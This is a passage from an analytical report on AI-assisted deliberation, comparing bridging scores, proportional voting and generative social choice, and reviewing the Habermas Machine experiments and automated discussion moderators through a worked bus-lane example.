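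A simplified version of the model shows what the intercept does on Station Road. Suppose passengers sit at +1 and shopkeepers at −1, everyone is equally agreeable, and votes count as +1 or −1. The average vote on the permanent lane is then +0.90 among passengers and −0.70 among shopkeepers. The model splits this into a slant of 0.80 and a shared part, the intercept, of 0.10. The shared part is 0.48 for the timed lane and 0.82 for the slogan (subtracting μ would lower all three equally). *Community by Design* prefers this method to the Polis product because it has a basis in regression analysis, but the slogan still ranks first.

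Konya and colleagues used both methods in a dialogue among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They worried that with many demographic groups, max-min agreement would reject a statement that bridged the central divide just because the software predicted, perhaps wrongly, that one small subgroup would dislike it. So they also accepted statements with a high intercept and little slant. This precaution is sensible and reduces the problem with taxi drivers, but it gives specific statements no advantage over slogans.

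### Groups of different sizes

So far the two groups have been equal in size. Now suppose that passengers are 80% of the voters and shopkeepers 20%, and that a slightly milder demand for a bus lane wins the support of 95% of passengers and 20% of shopkeepers.

| Statement | Passengers (80%) | Shopkeepers (20%) | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
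| Timed bus lane | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Milder demand | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The average now ranks the demand, which four in five shopkeepers reject, above the timed lane. The product and the minimum ignore group size and keep the timed lane well ahead. This is the advantage of a bridging score, and it matters whenever most participants come from one side. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) uses "bridging hypothesis" for the idea that cross-group approval identifies the right winner. The hypothesis is plausible as a defence against majorities, but a statement can win such approval without having any content.

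The Community Notes intercept gives the same ranking as long as zero stays midway between the camps. The penalty on large values determines where zero lies, because the model can fit the votes equally well after shifting everyone's position and adjusting the intercepts to match. When one camp is much larger, the penalty can pull zero towards it.

Bridging scores also protect only the groups that somebody has defined or the software has found. Suppose the two groups are passengers and shopkeepers, and one person in ten in each group uses a wheelchair. A statement that every wheelchair user rejects can still have 90% support in both groups.

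### When people rank statements instead of approving them

When somebody votes "agree" on two statements, the votes do not show whether they much prefer one of them. In the table with equal groups, 74% of residents approve of the timed lane. Suppose that all of them would choose it over the slogan. The timed lane would then win a direct contest by at least 74% to 26%, even though its approval is 17 points lower. The slogan's victory therefore depends partly on using a ballot that records approval instead of preference.

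In their 2021 paper, Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis is poor at ranking and prioritising. For that they recommend All Our Ideas, a tool in which people choose the statement they prefer from a pair. They also hope to let Polis participants mark a statement as important to them, which would help to distinguish strongly held views from indifferent votes.

Ranked ballots bring back the problem of majorities overriding minorities. The Habermas Machine's simulated election uses the Schulze rule, which compares statements in pairs. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that this rule lets even a slight majority override a minority. They propose a different test, the proportional veto core, which gives every coalition of voters a veto in proportion to its size, whether or not any software has identified the coalition. If 30% of voters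 all prefer the same set of alternatives to a statement, and that set makes up more than 70% of all possible statements, they can block the statement. The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block.

A language model can write an unlimited number of statements, so "70% of everything" needs a definition. Chooi and colleagues measure it by how often the model would produce each kind of statement. If a model writes a neutral summary 99 times out of 100 and an insult to a minority once, any coalition of more than 1% of voters that prefers the summaries can block the insult. The researchers score each statement by how much they would have to relax the test for it to pass, and a lower score means better common ground. On simulated preferences, the Schulze rule and simple plurality voting sometimes chose statements that passed only if the test was relaxed a lot. Consensus statements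 written by a language model usually needed little relaxation, unless the model had poor information about the population.

The veto core can defeat the slogan, but only if the drafting model writes enough workable proposals. Suppose that half of its drafts are workable proposals that the 74% all prefer to the slogan. A group that size can block the slogan if its members all prefer more than 26% of the drafts to it, so they succeed. If nine drafts in ten are interchangeable slogans, however, the workable proposals make up only a tenth, and blocking a slogan would take more than 90% of residents. A model that tends to write platitudes would therefore make them harder to block. Chooi and colleagues accept that organisers must choose the source of statements carefully so that voters find it acceptable. By this calculation, organisers should also check how much of what it writes is specific.

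### Choosing several statements

Organisers often publish a list instead of a single winner. Polis lists the statements with the most support among those who saw them, and Halpern and colleagues show that this amounts to approval voting, in which the candidates with the most approvals win. If 51% of participants like one set of statements and 49% like another, the whole list comes from the first set. To offset this, Polis also shows what distinguishes each group, but Halpern and colleagues note that this does not guarantee fair representation.

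Proportional approval voting addresses the problem by giving less weight to each further statement a voter approves of. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) traces it to the Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele, who proposed it in 1895. A voter's first approved statement on a list adds 1 to the list's score, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The list with the highest total wins.

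Suppose 100 Station Road residents must choose three statements out of four. All 100 approve of the slogan, P. The 55 passengers also approve of two bus measures, A1 (priority at the traffic lights) and A2 (a later last bus). The 45 shopkeepers also approve of B1, a loading bay.

| List | Total approvals | Proportional score |
|---|---|---|
| P, A1, A2 | 210 | 55 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) + 45 × 1 = 145.8 |
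| P, A1, B1 | 200 | 100 × (1 + 1/2) = 150 |
| A1, A2, B1 | 155 | 55 × (1 + 1/2) + 45 × 1 = 127.5 |

Counting approvals selects the slogan and both bus measures, so the shopkeepers get none of their own proposals. Proportional voting protects this minority by replacing the later bus with the loading bay, but it still selects the slogan.

Under proportional voting, a list can never score higher by leaving out a statement, P, that everyone approves of. If P replaces a statement on any list without it, people who approved of the removed statement still have as many statements they approve of, and everyone else has one more, so the score cannot fall. Proportional voting prevents a majority from taking every place, but if residents had written three different slogans that everyone approved of, the three together would score 183.3 and fill the list.

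A weaker standard lets the slogan do even more harm. Aziz and colleagues say that a list has justified representation if no large enough group that agrees on a candidate is left without any candidate it likes. With 100 voters and three places, a group of 34 is large enough. The 45 shopkeepers agree on the loading bay, but the list with the slogan and two bus measures passes without it because every shopkeeper also approves of the slogan.

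These calculations also assume that everyone votes on every statement. Halpern and colleagues prove that if the software decides in advance which statements each person will see, guaranteeing even justified representation can require an impractical number of voters. For some list lengths, that number grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. They solve this by using earlier votes to choose what later participants see. The number of voters needed then grows only a little faster than the number of statements, though still steeply with the length of the list.

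### What generative social choice guarantees

The rules above choose among existing statements. In generative social choice, a language model can write new ones and predict how each participant would rate them. Fish, Gölz and colleagues use this method in *Generative Social Choice* (2023) to produce a short list of statements that represents a population. They prove how well the list will represent that population if the model performs both tasks perfectly.

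Their standard, balanced justified representation, requires that *n* people can be matched to statements filling *k* places, about n/k people to each, without leaving any large group with a shared complaint. A group of at least n/k people has such a complaint if they would all rate the same statement at or above a certain level, but each of them is matched to a statement they rate below that level. The guarantee is modest, because a group has no complaint if even one member is matched to a statement they rate at or above that level.

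The procedure builds the list one statement at a time. It asks the model for the statement that would best satisfy the least satisfied member of some group of n/k people, adds it to the list, removes the people that statement suits best, and repeats with those who remain. Reading thousands of people's opinions at once would overload a model, but Fish and colleagues show that a random sample is enough, provided that the complexity of people's preferences is limited.

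Fish and colleagues invented a new standard because older ones can favour platitudes. The older standards add up a person's satisfaction with every statement on the list. Suppose the list has room for two statements and must serve two people. Each person has a statement that fits them exactly, which they rate 3 and the other person rates 0. Two milder statements get a 2 from both people. The mild pair gives each person a total of 4 and the exact pair gives each 3, so the mild pair wins. The researchers warn that in their setting this would produce lists of "vague, inoffensive statements", which would be little help to anyone trying to understand how opinions differ. Under the balanced standard, each person counts only the statement matched to them, so the exact pair wins by 3 to 2.

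Whether this helps on Station Road depends on what residents are asked. With yes-or-no approval, the list with the slogan and two bus measures still passes, because 34 shopkeepers are matched to the slogan and the other 11 are too few to complain. If residents instead rate how well each statement captures their view from 0 to 6, the result changes. Everyone rates the slogan 2, and each camp rates its own measures 5 and the other camp's 0. The list now fails because all 45 shopkeepers can complain that they are matched to a statement they rate 2 or lower when they would rate the loading bay 5. Choosing among the same four statements, the procedure picks one bus measure and the loading bay, and then the slogan for the remaining 33 people. A good drafting model might write a better statement for those 33.

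The advantage disappears if there is room for only one statement. The procedure then favours the statement with the highest minimum rating, which Fish and colleagues describe as a lowest common denominator. A slogan that everyone rates 2 would beat a reform that 99 people rate 5 and one person rates 0. The method represents specific views because it has room for several statements, and it offers no way to find a specific statement that everybody can share.

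Fish and colleagues tried the procedure on abortion policy. They surveyed 100 US residents, produced five statements, and showed them to a new sample of 100. The researchers matched each person in the new sample to one statement, and 84 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is a strong result on a divisive subject, but it comes from one small trial and measures how well people felt represented, not whether the statements would help them reach a decision.

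Real models also make mistakes. In the abortion data, the model's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the theory to allow for errors. If predictions can be wrong by one point in either direction, the guarantee allows a group's match to be two points worse than it could have been. If the model's statements attract only 80% of the best possible support, a group must be 1.25 times as large before the guarantee covers it.

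Their version also replaces the fixed number of statements with a word budget, and a statement represents people in proportion to its length. In a test on comments from a Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, they allowed 164 words for 41 people, or four words each. At that rate, the nine-word Station Road slogan could represent only two or three people, however many liked it. This limits how much of the population a single platitude can represent, though a list could still contain several. A language model rated the method's statements 3.54 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, against 2.54 to 3.06 for four alternatives. The residents were not asked to rate them.

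### How much depends on the invented percentages

The arithmetic proves that a platitude wins if every group likes it more than the alternatives, but not that real groups do. The figures of 92% and 90% for the slogan are assumptions, and modest changes to them reverse the result. If a quarter of the people who would have agreed with the slogan press "pass" instead, because they see no point in it, its support falls to 69% among passengers and 67.5% among shopkeepers. The timed lane then scores higher on the average, the product and the minimum.

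In real votes, both vague and specific statements can win broad support. In the Taiwanese conversation about ride-hailing, a call for fair regulation and a demand that drivers carry passenger liability insurance both did. Dong and colleagues measured ambiguity in four Polis datasets and found no stable tendency for more ambiguous statements to do better across groups.

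## Controlled experiments: the Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to statements that a model, the Habermas Machine, wrote from their own opinions. Invented votes can show what a scoring rule favours, but they can't show how people respond to such statements. The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, including the 2,473 who supplied the training data.

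### From opinions to a group statement

A session lasts about an hour. A group of usually five people works through three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and spends about 15 minutes on each:

1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The opinions average 65 words, and most include a reason as well as a position.
2. A generative model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate group statements.
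3. A reward model reads one person's opinion next to each candidate and predicts how that person would rank the 16. It does this for every member.
4. Software treats the predicted rankings as ballots and counts them by the Schulze method. The researchers run steps 2 to 4 several times, so that the group has several winners to compare.
5. The members rate and rank these statements themselves, and a second Schulze count, this time of real ballots, picks the initial winner.
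6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine drafts and selects revised statements in the same way, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the initial winner and the revised one.

Real votes therefore decide among the statements that members see, but predicted votes decide which statements they see.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The drafting model has 70 billion parameters and the reward model 1.4 billion. The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly for quality, and the reward model mainly on those participants' rankings, which they broke into pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model they used, the gap between two scores gives the probability that a person prefers one statement to the other:

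P(prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the person should prefer A about 73% of the time.

### A three-person election

Suppose a passenger, a shopkeeper and a taxi driver have written their opinions on the Station Road bus lane, and the model has drafted three statements. The table gives made-up predictions of how much each person would agree with each statement, from 1 to 7.

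| | Slogan | Timed lane | Permanent lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Shopkeeper | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Taxi driver | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 5.3 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Lowest | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The Schulze method uses only each person's ranking of the statements. The passenger and the shopkeeper prefer the timed lane to the slogan, so the timed lane wins that contest 2–1. The shopkeeper and the taxi driver prefer it to the permanent lane, so it wins that contest 2–1 as well. A statement that wins all its contests wins the election, so the group would see the timed lane. A rule based on the average or the lowest score would have picked the slogan.

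However, the ranked count does not inherently favor specific statements. If the model had predicted that the shopkeeper would rate the slogan 7 instead of 5, the slogan would have won both its contests. The taxi driver's strong dislike of the timed lane also counts no more than mild dislike would.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose seven people rank three statements, and A beats B by 5–2, B beats C by 5–2, and C beats A by 4–3. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, and a chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest victory. The chain from A through B to C has strength 5, while C's direct win over A has strength 4, so A ranks above C. A's direct win over B has strength 5, while B's chain through C to A has strength 4, so A also ranks above B and wins overall.

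Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method partly because near-copies of a statement do not split its vote, which matters when a language model writes the candidates. If three out of five people favour the timed lane and the model drafts three almost identical versions of it, each supporter might pick a different version as their first choice. The slogan would then win a count of first choices with two votes, but in a Schulze count each version still beats it 3–2.

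### The 2022 predecessor

An earlier system from many of the same researchers had no critiques and did not count ballots. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, recruited 3,211 people in 746 groups and used the reward model's scores directly. They combined the predicted scores u₁ to uₙ of a group's *n* members with a formula from welfare economics:

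W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much weight the formula gives to inequality. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average, which the researchers call utilitarian. As α grows, the lowest score counts for more, until it is the only one that counts. The researchers call this extreme Rawlsian, after John Rawls, who argued for judging a society by the position of its worst-off members. Suppose one statement scores 7, 7 and 2 with three people, and another scores 5 with all of them. The first ranks higher under the utilitarian rule (5.3 to 5) and the second under the Rawlsian rule (5 to 2). The order changes at an α of about 0.5.

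When people rated the winning drafts, the choice of rule made no reliable difference to the average or the lowest agreement. One likely reason is that one model wrote all 16 drafts from the same opinions, so the draft that pleased the average member usually pleased the least satisfied one too. The reward model may also have been too imprecise to distinguish the drafts. Either way, a fairer rule can help only if the drafts differ enough for the rules to pick different winners.

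In more than 70% of comparisons, the utilitarian version beat a model that worked only from written instructions. Participants also rated their favourite machine statement above their favourite opinion from another member 65% of the time. The second comparison is weak because people wrote those opinions to state their own views, not to win over the group.

A statement written to win a group's approval can leave out a substantive request, as one published example shows. Bakker and colleagues picked the example at random from cases where the group was divided. Asked whether to lower speed limits, one participant wanted lower limits in built-up areas and stricter enforcement. A second wanted lower limits in general, to cut pollution and deaths. A third thought the limits were mainly fine. The machine's statement began "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate" and called for stricter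 enforcement near schools and more public education about the effects of speeding. It left out lower limits, which two of the three participants had requested in some form and which would have changed the law. A single example can't show how often this happens.

### Against human mediators

In 2024 the researchers made a fairer comparison with human writers. They formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and paid them a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. In each round the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements also had 36% higher odds of a stronger endorsement and 54% higher odds of a better quality rating.

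The machine's lead over amateur mediators is real but modest. The mediators came from the same pool as everyone else and had a few minutes to write one statement, whereas the machine chose the best of 16. Neither had critiques to work from. The result doesn't show how the machine would do against a professional mediator, or against one who could talk to the group.

A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less illogical. They also thought the statements captured the majority view better and were less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

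Critiques improved the statements further. In three larger sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in all, people chose the revised statement over the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time. To rule out the possibility that people preferred the later version simply because they had put more work into it, the researchers had another 50 groups write critiques. They then showed these groups statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, even after the researchers controlled for length.

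### What the simulated election contributes

The researchers also ran ablations, tests that remove one component of a system to see how much it matters. Tessler and colleagues conclude in their 2026 paper that the simulated election (the reward model and vote count together) did the most to win endorsement. In the 2022 data, training the drafting model seems to have mattered more. It raised agreement by 0.40 on the researchers' statistical scale, and adding selection by predicted approval raised it by another 0.12. The later system used a different reward model and voting rule, which may explain the change.

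If selection accounts for most of the machine's effect, Goodhart's law would apply to that step, because the machine keeps the draft with the highest predicted approval. So far the selection pressure has been mild. If predicted approval followed a bell curve, the best of 16 drafts would be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average draft, compared with 3.2 for the best of a thousand. An organiser who ran the same procedure with thousands of drafts would be applying stronger selection than has been tested.

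### Could fluent writing explain the preference?

Language models write smoothly, and people may prefer smooth writing whatever it says. Bakker and colleagues say they do not know exactly why people preferred their system's statements, and that the statements may simply be more sensible or better written. Length is another possible cause. In the mediator experiment, the machine's statements averaged 126 words and the humans' 105, and longer statements did better on every measure. Tessler and colleagues still found stronger endorsement for the machine's statements after controlling for length, but they do not make the same claim about the 56% preference rate.

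Evidence from outside politics also suggests that polish helps. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers compared versions of research abstracts, and 45% preferred the version written by a person and edited by a language model. Purely human and purely machine-written abstracts each got 27–28%, so fluency alone did not make readers prefer an abstract.

Two results from the experiments show that the statements' content mattered. In 2022 the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the model's input. Members whose opinions were included agreed with the resulting statement by 0.47 points more, on a seven-point scale, than those whose opinions were left out. The two groups' ratings of its quality differed by only 0.10, which could be chance. A generic, well-written statement should have pleased both groups equally. The test with withheld critiques supports the same conclusion, because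 the same machine wrote both sets of statements.

A survey after each round complicates this. In 67% of rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Yet in 60% of rounds, they said that their view had not changed. So in at least 27% of rounds, participants must have said both that their view was unchanged and that the group statement expressed it better. They may have preferred the statement's prose, or found points in it that they had forgotten to make.

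Style therefore cannot fully explain the Habermas Machine's lead over human mediators, but nobody has measured how much it contributes. Researchers could test this directly by having a model polish the mediators' statements without changing their content, and then repeating the vote.

Another possible influence is that participants may have trusted the machine because they thought it more objective than its design choices justify. The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest this in a reply to the study, which the research group MINT summarises in *Letter in Science (2025)*. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements, so their trust in it could help to explain the high ratings. It would not explain why they preferred statements that used the critiques, since those competed only with other machine statements.

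### Whether groups became less divided

Before and after the session, participants rated how far they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers calculated a group agreement index, the gap between the percentages of members on each side. A five-person group split 3–2 scores 20, and one split 4–1 scores 60.

The index rose by about eight points on average. It rises by 40 when one member moves from the minority to the majority, so the average change is equivalent to one such move in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share in unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When asked directly, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds.

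In another 75 groups, members read and rated each other's opinions instead of a group statement, and the index did not change. This suggests that reading other people's opinions does not explain the effect by itself. But those groups also skipped the critiques and the second vote, so the extra round may have contributed. Nobody in either condition held a conversation, so the result does not show that the machine reduces division more than talking does.

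When groups preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, their views converged by a similar amount, even though there were no critiques. This analysis was exploratory and covered only the mediators' more successful statements, but it suggests that much of the convergence comes from reading a good joint statement, whoever writes it.

### Majority and minority views

Groups disagreed at the start of 77% of rounds. To see whose views the group statements reflected in these rounds, the researchers used a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. For each question, they drew a line between the numbers for "no" and those for "yes" and located each opinion and group statement on it. They then calculated how much weight each statement gave to the two sides.

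Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. If the majority's opinions average 0.8 on a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes) and the minority's average 0.2, the increase moves the statement slightly towards the minority, from 0.63 to 0.58. The weight probably rose because minority members have more to criticise in a first draft that leans towards the majority.

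These weights measure only where a text falls between yes and no. A statement can land near the middle because it contains a careful compromise or because it says very little. A shopkeeper's condition about deliveries could also be dropped without changing the text's position. The measure is also rough, since an opinion's position accounts for about 41% of the variation in how strongly its writer agreed or disagreed. The outside panel, which read the statements themselves, found the machine no better than the human mediators at including the minority's view, but it didn't measure ambiguity either.

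Participants moved towards the majority, even though the statements moved towards the minority. The majority grew in 29–32% of the divided rounds and the minority in 20–26%. The researchers tested whether participants shifted because most of the statements they saw favoured the majority, and found no such link. It remains unclear whether the majority's reasons persuaded them or they simply gave way.

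### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For the final experiment, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions. Endorsement was about as high as in the earlier experiments, and group agreement rose again.

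All the groups discussed the same questions, so the researchers could check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
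| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but this increase could be due to chance.

On asylum, a minority position became a narrow majority although the participants had heard no experts and received no briefing, so it matters whether the machine pushed them. The researchers found no significant link between how often the machine's statements leaned towards a position and how many people moved to it. That is reassuring, but they used the same rough measure of a text's position, and the sample was fairly small, so the test could have missed a bias.

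Calling the event an assembly is also an overstatement. It reproduced the deliberation stage but not the learning stage or the face-to-face discussion, and its statements did not go to a government for decision.

### What the experiments left out

The researchers measured endorsement, quality and positions on the issue. Sætra, writing for Communications of the ACM, objects that they did not measure whether participants came to understand opposing views better or to respect the people who held them. This practical objection is separate from the theorists' objections to rewarding agreement.

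*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. In some groups, each person first talked the issue through with a chatbot that asked them to reflect but did not steer them. Their later discussions scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on an index of discourse quality than those of groups without reflection. These participants also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them and a deeper understanding of those people's reasoning. The last two results are self-reported, but they show that an experiment of this size can include understanding as an outcome.

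When a question has a right answer, researchers can also check whether a group finds it. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 56.5% of groups with an AI facilitator picked the correct candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without one. Most of the Habermas Machine's questions have no right answer, so endorsement is a more reasonable measure for them. But endorsement doesn't show whether a group has agreed on a factual mistake, and the machine does not check facts.

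The experiments also provide little evidence of how long the changes last, because participants gave their final positions at the end of the session. Participants also didn't have to live with the result. Someone who endorses a statement in a paid study might read it much more closely if the council were going to act on it.

### Replications and successors

No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison with human mediators. Current language models are far more capable than Chinchilla. In 2024 the specially trained machine did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model given only instructions, but that may not hold for today's models.

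*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) rebuilt the procedure with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. It scored each statement by egalitarian perplexity, which measures how unexpected the text is to a language model given the opinion of the worst-served member, so lower is better. The rebuilt machine scored 15.54 with one candidate, 19.61 with 20 and 15.55 with 50, so holding the election over more drafts brought no clear gain. A simpler method that writes several statements and keeps the best did better at every size. The test used no human raters, and perplexity is a distant substitute for asking people whether they agree.

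*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) went further and replaced the participants with AI agents. On its public website, an agent interviews each user, then writes opinions, proposes statements and ranks them on the user's behalf. A Schulze count of the rankings picks the winning statement. Michiel Bakker worked on Habermolt and both earlier systems, so it is a successor to them rather than an independent check. At the time of the report, it had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, and only 8 of 91 users had ever corrected an opinion their agent submitted.

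The most relevant test compared ten ways of producing a statement for each of ten discussions. Two language models judged how well the agents' users would feel represented by each statement and how useful it would be to a policymaker. The table shows four of the methods. Representation is the share of consistent verdicts that favoured a method's statement over the one from a plain request. On the usefulness scale, 1 means pure principle, 2 means a direction without specifics, and 4 means a commitment that names who must do what.

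| Method | Representation (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Usefulness to a policymaker, 1–5 (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, plain request | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model, told to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Agents' statements, Schulze count | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Same rankings, Bradley–Terry count | 0.57 / 0.88 | 2.3 / 1.6 |

Low and colleagues conclude that representation and usefulness trade off, because keeping a statement close to everyone's view "tends to push it toward generic language". Their results support a narrower conclusion. The Schulze winners were vague, but slightly less so than what a model wrote when simply asked for a consensus, so the election did not make the statements vaguer than the model's default. An instruction to be specific changed usefulness much more than any voting rule did. The GPT judge predicted that users would feel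 much less well represented by the specific statements, while the Claude judge rated them almost as representative as the Schulze winners. The study covered ten discussions and no users rated the statements, so it cannot settle which judge is right.

Common-ground tools may also push a group that already leans one way further in that direction. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared an AI that looks for agreement with one that raises views missing from the discussion. With the first, more people moved further in the direction their group already favoured. Only 16 students took part, so the finding needs a larger trial before anyone relies on it. The Habermas Machine's group agreement index would not change if people already on the favoured side became more extreme, and it would rise if anyone switched to that side.

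## Experiments and simulations of AI that moderates live discussion

Unlike the Habermas Machine, some AI systems moderate live discussions and can affect who speaks, which arguments come up and when the group changes the subject. Few of these moderators score anything for agreement while people are talking. However, two recent benchmarks for AI mediators mainly measure how much closer a mediator brings the parties to agreement.

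### What an automated moderator does, turn by turn

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform runs video discussions for groups of about 8 to 15 people without a human moderator. Its designers explain the rules in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026). Participants click a button to speak for 45 seconds, or to join a queue that everyone can see if someone else is talking. Anyone may interrupt for 15 seconds, which pauses the speaker's clock. Early tests favoured this simple queue over a weighted one that shared out time slightly more equally but was harder to follow.

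A taxi driver who says nothing for three minutes gets a private message inviting him to speak. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, everyone gets one. For some messages, the software picks the argument the group has discussed least from a list that people checked beforehand, and asks about it. The software also transcribes what people say and estimates how toxic it is. When the estimate passes a threshold, the platform polls the other participants and sends the result to a human supervisor, who decides whether to step in.

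Any participant can propose moving on to the next topic. The proposal passes if at least two people agree and they make up more than half of those who respond. If only three of the ten residents respond, two of them can close the topic for everyone, even if the third wants to keep arguing. People already in the queue still get their turn.

Other AI moderators take part in the conversation. The facilitator in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) drafts a possible intervention after each message. It bases the draft on the task and the transcript, and has no access to participants' survey answers or demographic details. A rewording assistant is less visible, since it suggests a different phrasing to the person who is writing.

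| Task | What triggers it | Does it need a score? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing out speaking time | A queue and a clock | No |
| Prompting quiet members | A timer | No |
| Flagging abuse | A toxicity estimate or a banned word | Yes, predicted toxicity |
| Raising missing arguments | A comparison of the transcript with a prepared list | Sometimes, a measure of how much people have discussed each argument |
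| Suggesting rewording | A message that somebody is writing | No, though a model has to judge what would sound better |

None of these scores rewards consensus, but each tool still depends on somebody's judgement. The Stanford platform can prompt people only with arguments on its list. If the shopkeeper's real problem is that her supplier delivers frozen food at eight in the morning, and nobody listed it, no prompt will include it. Organisers therefore need people with different views to check the material. For a forum on AI agents in the United States and India, academics and civil society groups vetted the briefing materials for balance, according to Stanford FSI, the university's institute for international studies.

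### The Stanford platform and its poll on AI policy

More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025, mostly for Fishkin's Deliberative Polls and similar events. Participants in a poll answer a survey before and after their discussions, read balanced briefing materials and question experts, but nobody asks them to agree. At the end of a discussion, each group usually ranks its members' questions and sends two to the experts. Software can then select a set of questions that represents all the groups.

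In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which regulates software that makes or informs decisions about people. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people nationally and 52 in Colorado discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, as well as consumer rights and the legal duties of companies that build or use such systems. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. Its web page on the poll gives no figures for how far opinions moved. Gelauff and colleagues list what may be the same event under September 2025, with 186 participants.

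The control groups help separate the effect of taking part from changes that would have happened anyway, for instance because of the news. They cannot isolate the effect of the AI moderator, because participants also received briefing materials and heard each other's arguments. If participants came to favour stricter rules for hiring software, the cause could be a briefing paper, another participant or a prompt from the moderator.

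Two other trials come closer to isolating the effect of automated moderation. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* points out that much of the evidence that moderated discussion reduces polarisation comes from in-person meetings, which leaves open whether an automated version works as well. In Finland, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings. An audio-only trial in Nepal had mostly the same result.

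These results suggest that a queue, a timer and a structured agenda can replace a human moderator without much effect on how opinions change. They don't show that the AI features contribute anything, because no group used the same platform with those features switched off. The platform skips some prompts at random so its designers can estimate which ones work. Skipping prompts could show whether a prompt gets someone to speak, but it is a weaker test of whether prompts change anyone's opinion.

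Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Polarization* that when participants voiced support for a position, their group's opinion tended to shift towards it. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but no stronger when their arguments were new. These correlations don't prove that good reasons caused the shifts, but they suggest that a moderator may achieve more by asking people for their reasons than by increasing the number of arguments.

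A separate Stanford platform, built for Washington, DC, does look for agreement. Its AI moderator writes a consensus statement and the questions for the next round of discussion. A team member told the student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, that this can produce "higher quality results" (*HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*). That is a developer's own assessment, and testing it would require a comparison with unmoderated groups.

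### Randomised trials: more arguments, little effect on who speaks

Research on rewording assistants goes back at least to a 2023 experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) summarises the earlier work as showing that such assistants can improve how people rate a political conversation and strengthen democratic reciprocity, which is roughly the willingness to grant opponents the same respect and right to be heard. Politeness can help people listen, but neither outcome shows whether they understood what they disagreed about.

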